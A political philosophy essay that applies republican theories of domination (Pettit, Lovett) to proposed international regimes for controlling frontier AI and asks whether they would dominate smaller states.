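# Whether international control of frontier AI would dominate smaller states

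## What it means for one state, or a group of states, to dominate another

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A few companies build them, nearly all in the United States and China. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) estimates that the two countries hold about ninety per cent of the computing power behind such systems, and all fifty of the top-ranked models come from them. Training costs have grown about three and a half times a year since 2020, so most governments, hospitals and firms elsewhere rent access from abroad. "Smaller states" here means states that can neither build frontier AI alone nor block a decision of the states that can. The stronger ones, such as Japan and South Korea, are often called middle powers.

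Calls for international control have grown louder. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) reports that more than 133,000 people, including leading AI researchers, have signed a statement urging international action against the uncontrolled development of superintelligence. Britain's House of Lords debated a moratorium in early 2026. Many proposals would give authority over frontier AI to two or more great powers, an international agency or a joint project. Such an arrangement might free a smaller state that now depends on one leading power, or it might replace that power with a privileged group. Telling these outcomes apart requires a definition of domination.

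In a hypothetical small state of three million people, hospitals use a frontier model to read scans and draft discharge letters. The tax ministry uses it to check returns, and the state's cyber-security team uses it to find holes in government software before intruders do. The model runs in data centres abroad. An international board, founded by the powers whose companies build such models, licenses access country by country and may withdraw a licence when it judges that safety requires it. The board has never withdrawn a licence in ten years, but the foreign ministry has twice dropped a complaint against a founding member because nobody in the cabinet wanted to risk the board's reaction.

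The board is imaginary, but a single government has already caused something close to such a withdrawal. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told the American developer Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski write that businesses and government users in allied countries lost them without warning or contractual remedy. The department had published no criteria and at first made no exception for allies. International access to Fable, the more widely used model, returned on 1 July with tighter guardrails.

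### Domination without interference

The philosopher Philip Pettit did much to revive an old republican idea of freedom, which he explains through Roman slavery in *What Is Republicanism?* (2024), an interview published by the Groupe d'études géopolitiques. The Romans regarded a slave as unfree simply for having a master, even a kindly one who never gave an order. A citizen counted as free because the law protected him from having a master in the choices central to a human life.

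Pettit defines domination as subjection to a power that can interfere in one's choices and that one does not share in controlling, whether or not it interferes. He was arguing against the view, made famous by Isaiah Berlin, that freedom is the absence of interference. The small state has been free of the board for ten years on Berlin's view, but unfree that whole time on Pettit's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) lists the forms of interference Pettit has in mind, and the board could use all of them. It could remove an option by withdrawing the model, replace it by substituting a restricted version, or misrepresent it by giving the health ministry a false account of what the model can do.

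On 11 June 2026, nobody had interfered with foreign users of the two models. But the legal authority behind the directive dated from 2018, and those users had no control over it. They were subject to this power before they learned of it the next day. Fable's return in July restored their access to the model but did not change who held that power.

Interference can also occur without domination. Suppose the board suspends the model for a week because of a dangerous fault, under a rule that the small state helped write, can propose to amend and can challenge before someone other than the board. The hospitals suffer the same week of disruption, but the state has lost an option through a process it helps control, which is roughly how Pettit thinks of good domestic law. Rost gives Pettit's condition for state coercion as "equally shared control" over those in power, and applies it to an imagined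 superintelligent governor. Even a perfectly benevolent governor would dominate citizens who could not effectively contest its rule, and the same is true of a benevolent board and the states under it.

The usual objection to defining domination as a capacity for arbitrary interference is that it makes domination far too common. A carer could infect a patient's wound instead of cleaning it, and a strong neighbour could overpower a weak one. The philosopher Marilyn Friedman would count only actual or attempted arbitrary interference, and on that view the board's founders could cite their ten years of restraint in their defence. Republicans can answer that the relevant capacity is what someone can do without risk of sanction. A carer would risk prison by harming a patient, so the carer does not dominate the patient, but a board that nobody can sanction would still count as dominating.

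Friedman's version also misses the dropped complaints. Ronzoni (2024) observes in *How Should Republicans Conceive of Solidarity Beyond Borders?* that a dominator often need not act or even threaten to, because the possibility that it could act leads the weaker party to adjust its behaviour in advance. A count of withdrawn licences would not capture this effect.

### Three conditions

In *Should Republicans be Cosmopolitans?* (2016), the political theorist Frank Lovett says that people or groups suffer domination to the extent that they depend on a relationship in which someone else has arbitrary power over them. His 2010 book on the subject identified three conditions: leaving the relationship is hard, power within it is unequal, and the stronger side's power is arbitrary. The respective remedies are better opportunities elsewhere, a smaller imbalance of power, and effective rules on its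 use. Domination comes in degrees, so a reform may reduce it without ending it.

A small state depends on the board to the extent that it would be worse off without the board's licence. It could fall back on open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone with the hardware can run them. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the domestic infrastructure for this would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars, compared with billions for training at the frontier. These models may well be good enough for discharge letters, but the cyber-security team would feel the loss more. When British and American government testers examined the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 in July 2026, it achieved the most severe kind of software break-in on none of 41 tasks, while the most capable closed models did so on an average of twenty. The gap is narrowing, but the state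 would also need to have its fallback running in advance, since an order like the June directive can take effect in days.

Wealth does not guarantee that a state can escape domination either. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly invested about $148 billion in AI since early 2024, but it still accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China.

**Imbalance of power.** The board can stop work in the small state's hospitals, but would hardly notice if the state withheld its licence fees. Middle powers are better placed because, although they depend on American models, they could do some damage in return. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) points out that the American industry relies on Europe, Japan and South Korea for lithography machines, optics and high-bandwidth memory.

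Lovett dropped this condition in 2022. Andreas Schmidt had described two perfectly matched gunslingers, each able to kill the other at will, and argued that they dominate each other. Callum Zavos MacRae replied that the gunslingers do depend on each other's arbitrary will, but that complaints of domination have always been about unequal status. The dispute matters a lot for two great powers that can ruin each other, but it hardly affects the case of a state of three million people, whose position is unequal on any view. Keeping the condition makes domination slightly harder to prove, which seems right for such a serious charge. It also draws attention to anything that might give the weaker side leverage.

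Theorists disagree most about what makes power arbitrary. *What is arbitrary power?* (2017) separates three meanings: unconstrained power, power that those subject to it do not control, and power that nothing forces to track their interests.

If the board published its criteria for withdrawal and an independent court enforced them, its power would no longer be arbitrary on Lovett's earlier account, even if the founders had written the criteria to suit themselves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lovett was willing to say that apartheid, run with strict adherence to explicit rules, might have ceased to be domination while remaining oppressive. Pettit's later account also requires that the small state have a share in control, which it still would not have. On Pettit's earlier, interest-tracking account, the board might not dominate if its charter effectively forced it to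 serve every member's needs, but someone would have to decide what those needs are, probably the founders.

Lovett is right that predictable rules are valuable, since a hospital can plan around a published criterion but not around an official's mood. But rules may constrain each official while leaving the group that writes them as free as before. White voters in the American South, for example, made laws for people they kept from voting. The philosopher Christopher McCammon calls this kind of power "deliberatively isolated", because those who hold it consult only their own sense of how things should be. Similarly, a founders' charter could bind the board's director tightly but let the founders rewrite it at will. So it seems best to treat published, enforced rules as reducing domination and to keep Pettit's shared control as the standard for ending it.

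That standard also has a problem, because a single citizen of a large country has no meaningful control over its government, and one state among some 190 would have little more control over a world body. Pettit's defenders can reply that a fair share of control is enough, but how large a share is fair, and whether a vote provides it, depend on the voting rules.

### From persons to states

In 1997 Pettit still held that the victim of domination is always a person or persons, even where the dominator aims at a group. By 2010, in "A Republican Law of Peoples", he was applying the idea to states because of how their domination affects citizens. He argued that people control a free state through elections, contestation and accountability, and that this control is worth less to them if an outside power can override what their state does. Gädeke (2016), in *The Domination of States*, quotes his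 slogan that a state should be "internationally undominated, domestically undominating". Pettit (2016), in *The Globalized Republican Ideal*, names international agencies and multinational corporations alongside other states as possible dominators, so being international does not exempt a treaty body.

*What is a Free State?* (Laborde and Ronzoni, 2016) also argues that people who live in a dominated state are themselves exposed to domination. A formally sovereign state can still be dominated. Ronzoni argues that a country may hold regular elections and still have its most important decisions made far from democratic scrutiny. Voters in the small state can dismiss a health minister over failing hospitals, but they cannot dismiss the board. *Digital Domination* (2025), an essay on republican liberty and AI, treats the multinational questions as paramount on the grounds that AI cannot be regulated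 well unless they are addressed.

Protecting states from outside domination can also protect governments that dominate their own people. With guaranteed access to frontier models, a government that uses them to spy on its whole population would be free from domination by other states while dominating its citizens. Pettit therefore gives a full claim against outside domination only to representative states, which include some undemocratic states if they function and do not oppress their people. He writes that it "would be madness" to hail the external freedom of an oppressive state as an ideal, since it could license mass murder. On this view, a board that cuts off the spying government's access may be helping that country's people.

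Gädeke disagrees, arguing that outside domination takes from a people its power to constitute a state of its own, however bad the present one is. A beneficial intervention cannot make up for that, because domination is a continuing relation, not a single act. Gädeke would recognise every state as a member of the international order. The AI case gives the argument some force, because withdrawing a country's licence cuts off AI for its hospitals as well as its surveillance ministry, and its citizens control neither the ministry nor the board. It follows that a bad government is no reason to deny its people all standing before the board, though not that the board should never act.

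### When the dominator is a group

It is fairly easy to say when one government holds power over another. It is harder with several governments, because of what Keith Dowding calls the coalition problem. For anyone, at any time, some group of others could stop them from doing what they want. If that were enough for domination, every state would always be dominating others and being dominated, so the word would be useless.

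Pettit and Christian List argue that a group dominates only when it is an agent, with shared intentions and an organised way of acting on them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds Lovett's looser notion of a "latent team", whose members have solved, or are about to solve, the problem of acting together. Washington and Beijing could in principle agree tomorrow to cut off the small state, but without a standing arrangement between them that is only a possibility. A board with a staff, a budget and a voting rule is different, because its founders set it up to act together. Creating it may take power away from each founder while also producing a new joint dominator.

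In a passage that Lovett quotes, Laborde and Ronzoni write that international institutions often "amplify, rather than bind, interstate power", and that weak states have little choice but to join and little influence once inside. Lovett's example is the World Trade Organization. Whether an international body for AI would have the same effect depends on its rules.

### Inequality and domination

Critics of international control tend to conflate complaints about influence, duties and domination. Suppose a committee that writes technical standards for testing models gives a great power twenty votes and a small state one. The small state has less influence and may fairly complain about that, but if it can ignore the standards with only minor consequences, the voting rule doesn't allow anyone to dominate it.

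A treaty can place heavier duties on stronger states or on weaker ones. It might require inspections only at the largest data centres, most of which are in the United States and China. Or it might forbid every state except its founders to train models above a certain size. That ban would take a real option from South Korea but little, for now, from a small state that could never have afforded such a model. Whether the ban amounts to domination depends on further facts, such as who can change it and what a state can do if it objects or wants to leave.

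American export policy shows both the value and the limits of putting unequal treatment into a written rule. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published a framework that sorted countries into tiers. Eighteen close allies received preferential access, countries under arms embargo faced near-total restriction, and the rest faced caps on the computing power they could import. Allies in the middle tier protested, but they could read the rule and see where they stood, which no one could do with the letter of June 2026. However, nothing in the framework constrained the US government itself, and the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025, before its main obligations took effect.

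One state can dominate another even under equal rules. A treaty could give every party the same right to suspend exports of frontier AI to any other, but of the roughly 190 states with that right, only two would export much frontier AI.

Theorists who see domination as a matter of standing, such as Gädeke and MacRae, would not draw the line so sharply. For them, a treaty that makes some states licensors and the rest applicants ranks its parties before anyone refuses a licence. The diplomats who dropped those two complaints would probably agree. But if ranking alone were enough for domination, the standards committee with its lopsided votes would dominate the small state just as the board does, even though only the board can shut down the state's hospital systems.

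## Designs for shared control of frontier AI

Several published designs would give a real body much the same power as the imaginary board. Earlier proposals would have given it less. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023) described four models: a scientific commission, a partnership to spread access to advanced AI, a joint project for safety research, and an organisation that would set safety standards and perhaps monitor compliance. Ho and colleagues were unsure what would persuade states to join the standards body. Later designs would give states a reason to join by withholding chips or models from those that stay out. This would also give whoever runs the body power over every state that needs these supplies.

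*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) borrows from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets standards and inspects nuclear sites, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which allows five states nuclear weapons and forbids them to its other parties. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a worldwide halt on work towards AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026) proposes instead that a group of democracies build such a system together. Other proposals would put control under the United Nations.

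| Design | Who decides | Whom it binds | What a state outside the inner group receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield's agency and chip agreement | An inspection agency, probably of US allies without China, backed by the few states that make advanced chips | Every state that wants those chips in quantity | Chips if the agency finds it compliant |
| Scher and colleagues' halt | The United States and China, each with a veto | All parties, including those two; non-parties also face enforcement | Supervised use of chips and existing AI if it joins; no new chips if it doesn't |
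| Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI" | The United States on most questions; a two-thirds majority on major ones | Members, and any state that wants to trade in AI | In good standing, access to models, trade and a share of profits; otherwise no AI-related trade |
| UN-led project | The General Assembly, the Security Council or a new treaty body, depending on the version | Potentially every state | Terms vary or remain unwritten |

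### An inspection agency and a chip agreement

Belfield's International AI Agency would write safety standards for frontier training, check that companies and data centres met them, and promote wider access to the technology. To support the agency, parties to the Secure Chips Agreement would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that it had not found compliant. The restriction would cover roughly one chip in 400,000, so it would not affect phones and ordinary computers. A state could not escape it for long by stockpiling, because each generation of AI chips goes out of date within months or years.

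The agreement could work with only a few members. The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea are home to the companies that dominate the supply chain, and many of its steps depend on a single company. Belfield sees a case for bringing China into the agency, since a shared forum would make it harder for one side to undercut the other on safety. But he expects the agency to be made up of US allies, because of the general rivalry with China, China's objections to American export controls and Western fears of espionage.

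Under Belfield's proposal, a small state that wanted to build a national data centre for its hospitals and tax ministry would first have to adopt the agency's standards, track its advanced chips and be found compliant. If it were found non-compliant, the participating states would stop selling it large quantities of chips until it complied. Belfield sets no voting rule for the agency and does not say who would hear the state's appeal against a finding.

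On the three-condition test, the state would depend heavily on the chip exporters and have little power over them. Published standards would make the exporters' power less arbitrary than that of the official who wrote the June 2026 letter. But the state would share control only if it helped to write the standards, and the design does not specify whether it would.

*International AI Institutions*, a literature review, describes a variant by Robert Trager and colleagues in which the international body certifies whole jurisdictions instead of inspecting firms. Each government would run its own regulator, and the body could lend monitoring staff to governments that have none. Small states would face fewer foreign inspections. But the penalty for being uncertified would extend beyond chips, since members would put up trade barriers against uncertified jurisdictions and against anyone whose supply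 chain used AI from those jurisdictions.

Belfield accepts that critics may see the chip agreement as "an unfair divide" between states, as they do the NPT. He expects big chip importers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia to resent it. He answers that American export controls already affect the whole world market and will stay for the foreseeable future, so critics have to compare the agreement with those controls, not with free trade. A written path to compliance would improve on those controls. But Washington soon dropped its tiered chip rule, and nothing in Belfield's design would stop the exporting states from similarly abandoning the terms they had agreed with a small importer.

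Belfield also proposes a joint project in which the United States and its allies would pool money and train frontier models together. He considers deciding by consensus, by one vote per state or by votes partly tied to contributions, and concludes that each risks gridlock or the United States being outvoted. He therefore expects Washington to notify and consult its partners and then make the decisions itself. The data centres would be in the United States, under American security. He models the project on the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies share the cost and get limited access while the US government gets the new capabilities first. Allies could threaten to leave and take their chip-making equipment and researchers with them, though Belfield doubts that Japan or South Korea could risk this while they rely on American protection. Allies would thus share the funding much more than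 the control, and states that had not contributed would have even less say.

### A council of two

The halt that Scher and colleagues propose would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), slightly less than the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval. Any cluster with more computing power than sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be housed in a declared and monitored facility. People could keep using existing models.

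These limits apply to the United States and China as well as other states, so the halt would burden American companies far more than a state that was never going to train a frontier model. In this respect it is fairer than the NPT, but control over it would be unequal. A technical body would do the daily work under an Executive Council, whose only members at first would be the United States and China. The Council would act only by consensus. It would appoint the technical body's director and could recall them, and either member could veto the body's decisions.

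The small state's health ministry might want to retrain an existing model on the national language and its own medical records. Training on sixteen H100s would reach the lower threshold in about a week. For a longer run, the ministry would have to report its code and data to the technical body and wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, either of whom could refuse. The technical body can exempt medical projects, but each Council member can veto the exemption.

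If the ministry suspected that an inspector had refused because of an unrelated trade dispute, it could raise the matter with the other government and then ask the Council to adjudicate. But the inspector's government would sit on the Council and could block any action. Any party may also request a surprise inspection of a suspicious site, but the Council must agree unanimously, so Washington and Beijing can each block inspections of their own facilities, while the small state cannot.

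The ministry also could do little to change the rules. Parties may recommend amendments, but the Council can reject them. The draft's commentary says that major revisions need "substantial support from the parties", but under the article itself an amendment takes effect as soon as the Council agrees, which at first means two governments. All parties would be invited to a review conference every three years, but the draft gives it no power to make amendments.

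A state leaving the agreement would have to give a year's notice and hand over or disable its larger chip clusters and any chip-making equipment. Non-parties could not normally buy AI chips, but they could rent monitored ones abroad. Any party could take "Protective Actions", including cyberattacks and military strikes, against any state, whether or not it had joined, if there was credible evidence that the state was working towards superintelligence. The draft makes force a last resort, forbids annexation and has the Council review whether each action is necessary and proportionate. All parties would have the same right to act, but few could use it against a great power.

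A small state would meet all three of Lovett's conditions for domination under this agreement. It could leave only by giving up most of its AI hardware, it would have far less power than either Council member, and it would have to follow published thresholds that the Council was free to rewrite. Washington and Beijing would be much better protected, since each could stop the other from using the Council against it.

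Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the two countries would have an "outsized say". They defend this partly by arguing that AI changes fast, and the agreement can adapt sooner if fewer governments must approve changes to it. They would allow other states to join the Council, probably ones with significant power or leverage over AI development. They also concede that tracking researchers and centralising chips could help authoritarian governments, but think the present course is worse because it could leave superintelligence in the hands of perhaps one to ten people.

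The argument from speed applies to thresholds, since one that proves too high may need lowering within days. But the draft already lets the technical body's director do that in an emergency, for thirty days, before the Council has to approve it. Judging disputes and changing how the agreement is governed are less urgent, so a wider body could do both without delaying a response to a dangerous training run.

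### Shares in a joint project

"Intelsat for AGI" is named after the international organisation that built and owned the global satellite communications system. In the overview of its research series, Forethought presents Intelsat as proof that several countries can build a strategically important commercial technology together, to the benefit of both the United States and its allies. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The project would hire one or more existing companies to build AGI, and members would agree not to train frontier systems outside the project.

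The plan has nine founding members. Five form the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are essential to the chip supply chain. Forethought leaves out Taiwan to make it easier for China to join later, and leaves out China because it presumes that the United States would refuse to include it.

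The United States would hold 52% of the equity, and the other eight founders would share 15%. Other governments, companies and individuals could buy another 23% in stages, but only countries would get votes with their shares. The remaining 10% would go to countries in good standing, with half split equally and half split by population.

If about 190 countries qualified, a state of three million people would receive roughly 0.03%. In a project worth a trillion dollars, that would be about $300 million, or $100 per citizen. This share probably wouldn't give the state any influence. The draft treaty lists influence over decisions among the benefits that only members have. A country also needs more than 1% of the investment for a seat on the board, and even India's share of the reserve would be only about 0.9%.

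Votes are proportional to equity, so the United States could settle most questions alone. For major ones, such as when to deploy a model, whether to release its weights (the trained parameters) and what principles it should follow, the plan requires two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The draft treaty in the appendix omits the second requirement. This would weaken a founder like New Zealand, which has a very small share of the votes but would count as much as Germany toward the two-thirds of founders. The omission matters less to non-founders, because the founders' combined 67% of the votes is enough for a two-thirds majority under either version.

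A non-member country would be in good standing if it had not trained a model using more than 10²⁷ operations without permission and had not attacked a member, by cyberattack or otherwise. In return, it could buy restricted access to the project's models, trade in AI products and receive a fraction of the profits. Members would also promise not to use AI to violate its sovereignty. Only members could buy frontier chips. A country that lost its good standing would lose its access to the models, its share of the profits and all AI-related trade.

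The hypothetical small state could easily meet these conditions, since it has no prospect of training such a model. The risk is that the founders could decide whether a country is in good standing without any outside vote, because this is a major decision. If they accused the small state of a cyberattack that it denied, its hospitals would lose the model and its exporters would lose their market. The draft treaty provides no one outside the project to hear its case.

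By Lovett's conditions, this small state would depend heavily on the project and have almost no power in it. The project's written tests of good conduct would give it some protection by narrowing the grounds for excluding it, but the founders could both interpret and amend those tests. The eight founders other than the United States would be better off. Forethought proposes giving them access to kill switches in the data centres and holding the model weights in encrypted parts, so that the United States could not easily seize the system.

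Forethought openly calls the founding group "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population" and says it is not happy about this. It also says that the plan lets the United States "entrench its dominance in AI". It argues that a small group may be the only feasible route to any real international governance of AGI, and that the alternative is one nation making all the decisions. Forethought presents the plan as work in progress and expects many of the details to be wrong.

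### A project run through the United Nations

Forethought discusses a single UN-led project as an alternative to its own plan but does not draft a charter for it. *International AI Institutions* collects several older proposals that suggest what such a charter might contain. Alexey Turchin and colleagues imagined a UN-backed control agency that would amount to a world government for AI. The Elders, a group of former world leaders, wanted states to use the General Assembly to request a treaty creating an AI safety agency. Another proposal would model a convention on the UN climate treaty, with a parliamentary assembly to supervise the inspectors. Under yet another, the Security Council could authorise force against violators in extreme cases.

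A vote in the General Assembly would give the small state the same formal say as the United States. Enforcement through the Security Council would again create an inner group, this time the five permanent members, each of which can block action. So the small state's position depends a lot on which UN organ makes the final decisions. If the Assembly or a similar body governed, power within the project would be far less unequal, and the state would come closer to Pettit's shared control than in any other design here. This design would also be the hardest to leave, because a truly global project would leave no other supplier.

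Forethought prefers its own plan because a UN project would be less feasible, would require more concessions to authoritarian countries, and could stall in the Security Council. It grants that a UN project would be more legitimate and more likely to include China, which would lower the risk of a race or a war.

Feasibility seems the strongest of these objections. The US government and the companies under its jurisdiction hold most of what such a project would need, and an Assembly majority could not make them hand it over. Stalemate is also a real danger, because a deadlocked Council could not stop a reckless project by a permanent member or its ally, but the same deadlock would prevent the Council from authorising sanctions against a small state. Forethought's own plan invites China to join, so the disagreement about authoritarian governments is partly over how much say they should have.

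Open membership would not guarantee small states any influence either. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026) contrasts a body proposed by China, which any sovereign state could join, with the American-led network of AI safety institutes, which admits states that already share certain values. A small state would get into China's organisation more easily, but its influence there would depend on the voting rules.

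### The case for starting small

Belfield, Forethought, and Scher and colleagues all defend small founding groups on the grounds that the alternatives could be worse. International control cannot work without the United States, and perhaps not without China, and neither will accept the same vote as a state of three million people. Large groups also take longer to agree, and there may not be much time. If states fail to agree, a single government or company could end up with the power they hoped to share. On this argument, even an excluded state should prefer a small founding group to no agreement, because several founders can at least restrain one another.

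There is some evidence for the fear behind shared control, which is that one state or project could gain a decisive lead in AI. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that a US congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project for AGI in 2024, and that President Trump has said that whoever wins AI wins. They think a state that gained a decisive lead through superintelligence could become the ruler of an international system that now has none. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that nobody can rule out very fast progress concentrated in a single project.

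But Rendall and colleagues also say that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and they report that some analysts think espionage would make any lead short-lived. If so, the realistic alternative to a club may be several competing suppliers. That could well be more dangerous for the world, since competition encourages developers to cut corners on safety. But it might leave the small state more independent, because a ministry that loses its American model can turn to a Chinese one. Forethought concedes that an international project would be more centralised than regulated private companies, and so could lead to more concentration and abuse of power. The claim that the club is the lesser evil is therefore much stronger if the alternative is a single hegemon than if it is several competing suppliers.

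It also matters why equal terms are infeasible. Some obstacles are technical. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the main international proposals, including Belfield's, depend on tools, such as reliable metering inside chips, that do not yet exist at the required standard. Until they do, verification will rely heavily on inspectors and national intelligence services, and the great powers have the best of those. Negotiators cannot change this. The 52% share, by contrast, depends on an American decision. Forethought proposes it because the United States is dominant and would probably refuse a smaller one. A diplomat from a small state may have to accept that decision as a fact of the negotiation, but the resulting arrangement may still be unfair to the small state and leave it dominated.

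Even if shared control has to begin with a small group, that group can expand later. Forethought describes its treaty as interim and wants permanent arrangements within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. The draft doesn't require those arrangements to give outsiders more votes, or guarantee outsiders a part in writing them. By then the founders might own the most powerful technology ever built, which would leave them little need to offer anyone better terms. Scher and colleagues likewise allow the Council to grow, but once the agreement is in force, only existing members could change its composition. A founding text could instead fix a date for widening the vote and give the excluded states a part in negotiating it. If the founders really do regard their privileges as temporary, they would give up little at the start by agreeing to this.

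## Whether rule by several powers is less objectionable than rule by one

Defenders of a small founding group count on its members to restrain one another. If they are right, a small state should prefer joint rule by two or more great powers (a condominium) to rule by a single state strong enough to set terms for the others (a hegemon). Critics reply that the small state has no say under either. Some think a condominium would be worse for the small state, because it could no longer play one power off against another.

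### Several rulers or one

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant preferred a federation of separate states to a universal monarchy, which he expected to become a "soulless despotism" and then collapse into anarchy. Similarly, if one state controlled all frontier AI and a reckless or cruel leader came to power there, other states might be too weak to resist. With two powers in charge, the same danger would arise only if both governments came under such leaders, or if the worse government won over the better one.

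Needing a partner's consent also affects how a power behaves before it acts. The June 2026 letter that cut foreign users off from Anthropic's models required a decision by only one department of one government. If that government had needed to persuade another first, it would have had to give reasons, and its allies might have heard of the plan in time to object.

James Madison defended the separation of powers in the US constitution on similar grounds in 1788, writing that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition". But the officials Madison had in mind all depended, directly or indirectly, on the same citizens. The members of a condominium would answer to different publics, or in China's case to a ruling party, and none of them would answer to the small state. Each would have a strong reason to protect itself from its partner, but only a weak reason to protect anyone else. The draft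 US-China Executive Council would work this way, since its two vetoes protect the two states that hold them.

Roman law allowed joint ownership, so the slave in Pettit's Roman example could have had two masters. Each owner's rights limited the other's. But in classical law, if only one of them formally freed the slave, the slave remained enslaved and that owner's share passed to the other. So having two masters could make it harder to become free.

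Rivalry between powers can give a small state an alternative that joint rule would remove. In July 1956 the United States withdrew its offer to help pay for Egypt's Aswan High Dam, and two years later the Soviet Union agreed to finance the first stage. If the two powers had decided together, Egypt would probably have had to accept their terms or go without their money.

Buyers of AI have a similar choice today. The economist Alicia García Herrero (2026) reports in *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* that American models' share of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different models, fell from around 70% to closer to 30% in a year. The Chinese company DeepSeek charges $0.14 per million input tokens (short chunks of text) for its V4 Flash model, while OpenAI charges $5 for GPT-5.5. Switching to a Chinese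 model can therefore save a ministry money, at least for work that doesn't need a frontier model. A joint licensing board could prevent that switch, although it could not delete open-weight models already running on the ministry's own machines.

Rivalry between powers has also done small states great harm, as when the Cold War superpowers armed opposing sides in Angola's civil war. Small states gain when powers compete for customers, but not when they compete for military advantage. A treaty could in principle restrain an AI arms race while leaving the market open, but joint rule by powers that license all access would suppress both kinds of competition.

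### What requiring agreement does to the odds

Suppose that in any given dispute, each of two powers independently wants to cut the small state off with probability 0.3. A sole hegemon with the same probability of wanting to do so would act with probability 0.3. If the two powers must agree, they act with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. If either may act alone, the probability that at least one does is 1 − (0.7 × 0.7) = 0.51. Two powers can therefore be much safer than one or much more dangerous, depending on whether both must agree.

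Independence is a strong assumption, because the powers may share fears or enemies. If *r* is the correlation between their wishes, the probability of action is 0.09 + 0.21*r* when they must agree and 0.51 − 0.21*r* when either may act alone.

| How the two powers' wishes are related | Both must agree | Either may act alone |
|---|---|---|
| They never want to act in the same dispute | 0 | 0.60 |
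| Independent | 0.09 | 0.51 |
| Partly aligned (*r* = 0.5) | 0.195 | 0.405 |
| Always the same | 0.30 | 0.30 |

When the powers' wishes always coincide, all the figures are 0.3, and the small state gains nothing from having two rulers. A condominium would probably bring its members' wishes closer together, because they would read the same inspection reports and share an interest in keeping new competitors out.

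Bargaining between the two powers could be worse still. If each backs the other's cut-offs in return for the same favour later, any cut-off that either wants will go through. The probability of a cut-off then rises to 0.51, compared with 0.3 under the hegemon, even though the rules still require both powers to consent.

These figures also count all cut-offs equally, but losing one of two suppliers is much less serious than losing both. If the powers sell their models separately and decide independently, the small state has a 0.51 chance of losing at least one supplier but only a 0.09 chance of losing both. Under a condominium whose members must agree, the chance of losing both is also 0.09. So for a state that can switch suppliers within days, the condominium prevents the least harmful cut-offs. It doesn't reduce the risk of a total loss, and may raise it by bringing the powers' wishes closer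 together. A hospital system that would need a year to switch has much more to gain from the agreement rule, because losing even one supplier could be a disaster.

The rule can also block action that a small state would welcome. If each power independently wanted to stop a reckless AI project with probability 0.8, both would want to with probability only 0.64.

### Why a small chance of interference can still be domination

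A health minister would be right to want the risk of a cut-off in each dispute to fall from 0.3 to 0.09, but the state would still fear being cut off. Over ten independent disputes, a 0.09 risk in each gives about a 61% chance of at least one cut-off, so the state's diplomats would still consider how the two powers might react before making a complaint.

For Pettit, even a far lower figure would not show that the small state is free. Suppose it gets the probability of interference down to 0.01 by praising both powers in public, voting with them at the UN and dropping its complaints. If being free just meant facing a low probability of interference, the state would have made itself freer by flattery. Pettit argued against Isaiah Berlin in a 2011 article that people cannot free themselves by ingratiating themselves with the powerful.

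The philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who understand freedom in terms of interference and its probability, have a good answer. On their account, a state that flatters to keep the model does lose freedom, because it can no longer both keep the model and voice its complaints, and doing both counts as an option. Carter, Kramer and Pettit would therefore all count the dropped complaints as a loss. They still disagree about two kindly powers that would almost certainly never interfere, whatever the small state did. Carter and Kramer would say that the state has lost almost no freedom, while for Pettit that would depend on why the powers hold back.

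The reason the probability is low affects how long it will stay low and who can change it. It might be 0.09 because the two powers distrust each other, and a single successful summit could end that distrust. Or it might be 0.09 because of a rule that the small state helped to write and can enforce, and only then would the state have a share in control.

Still, domination comes in degrees on Lovett's account, and an agreement rule would stop either power from cutting off the small state on its own whim. The two could still do so together, so they would jointly dominate the state, though they would act less often than a hegemon would.

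### Whether every possible coalition dominates

One could argue that a treaty between two great powers cannot create a new dominator, since they could already have combined against a small state. Thomas Simpson's *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017) bases a general objection to Pettit's theory on the coalition problem, the fact that some group of others could always overpower any given person. Republicans rely on the state to prevent this, but its laws work only while enough people are willing to uphold them, and those people could combine to override the laws. If their ability to do so is enough for domination, no constitution could end it.

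Lovett and Pettit replied in *Preserving Republican Freedom* (2018) by distinguishing the power a group already has from the power people would gain if they managed to form a group. A scattered population would first have to agree on a victim and a plan, and overcome the laws and habits that keep its members apart. A gang that meets every week already has the power to rob people, even in weeks when it doesn't use it.

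This is convincing for millions of citizens who have never met, but less so for two governments with embassies, regular summits and a direct line. They could quickly work out a joint plan. However, they would face an obstacle that the gang does not, because if Washington cut off the small state, Beijing could win a customer by refusing to join in, and vice versa. As long as each power profits from undercutting the other, they probably won't act together against the small state.

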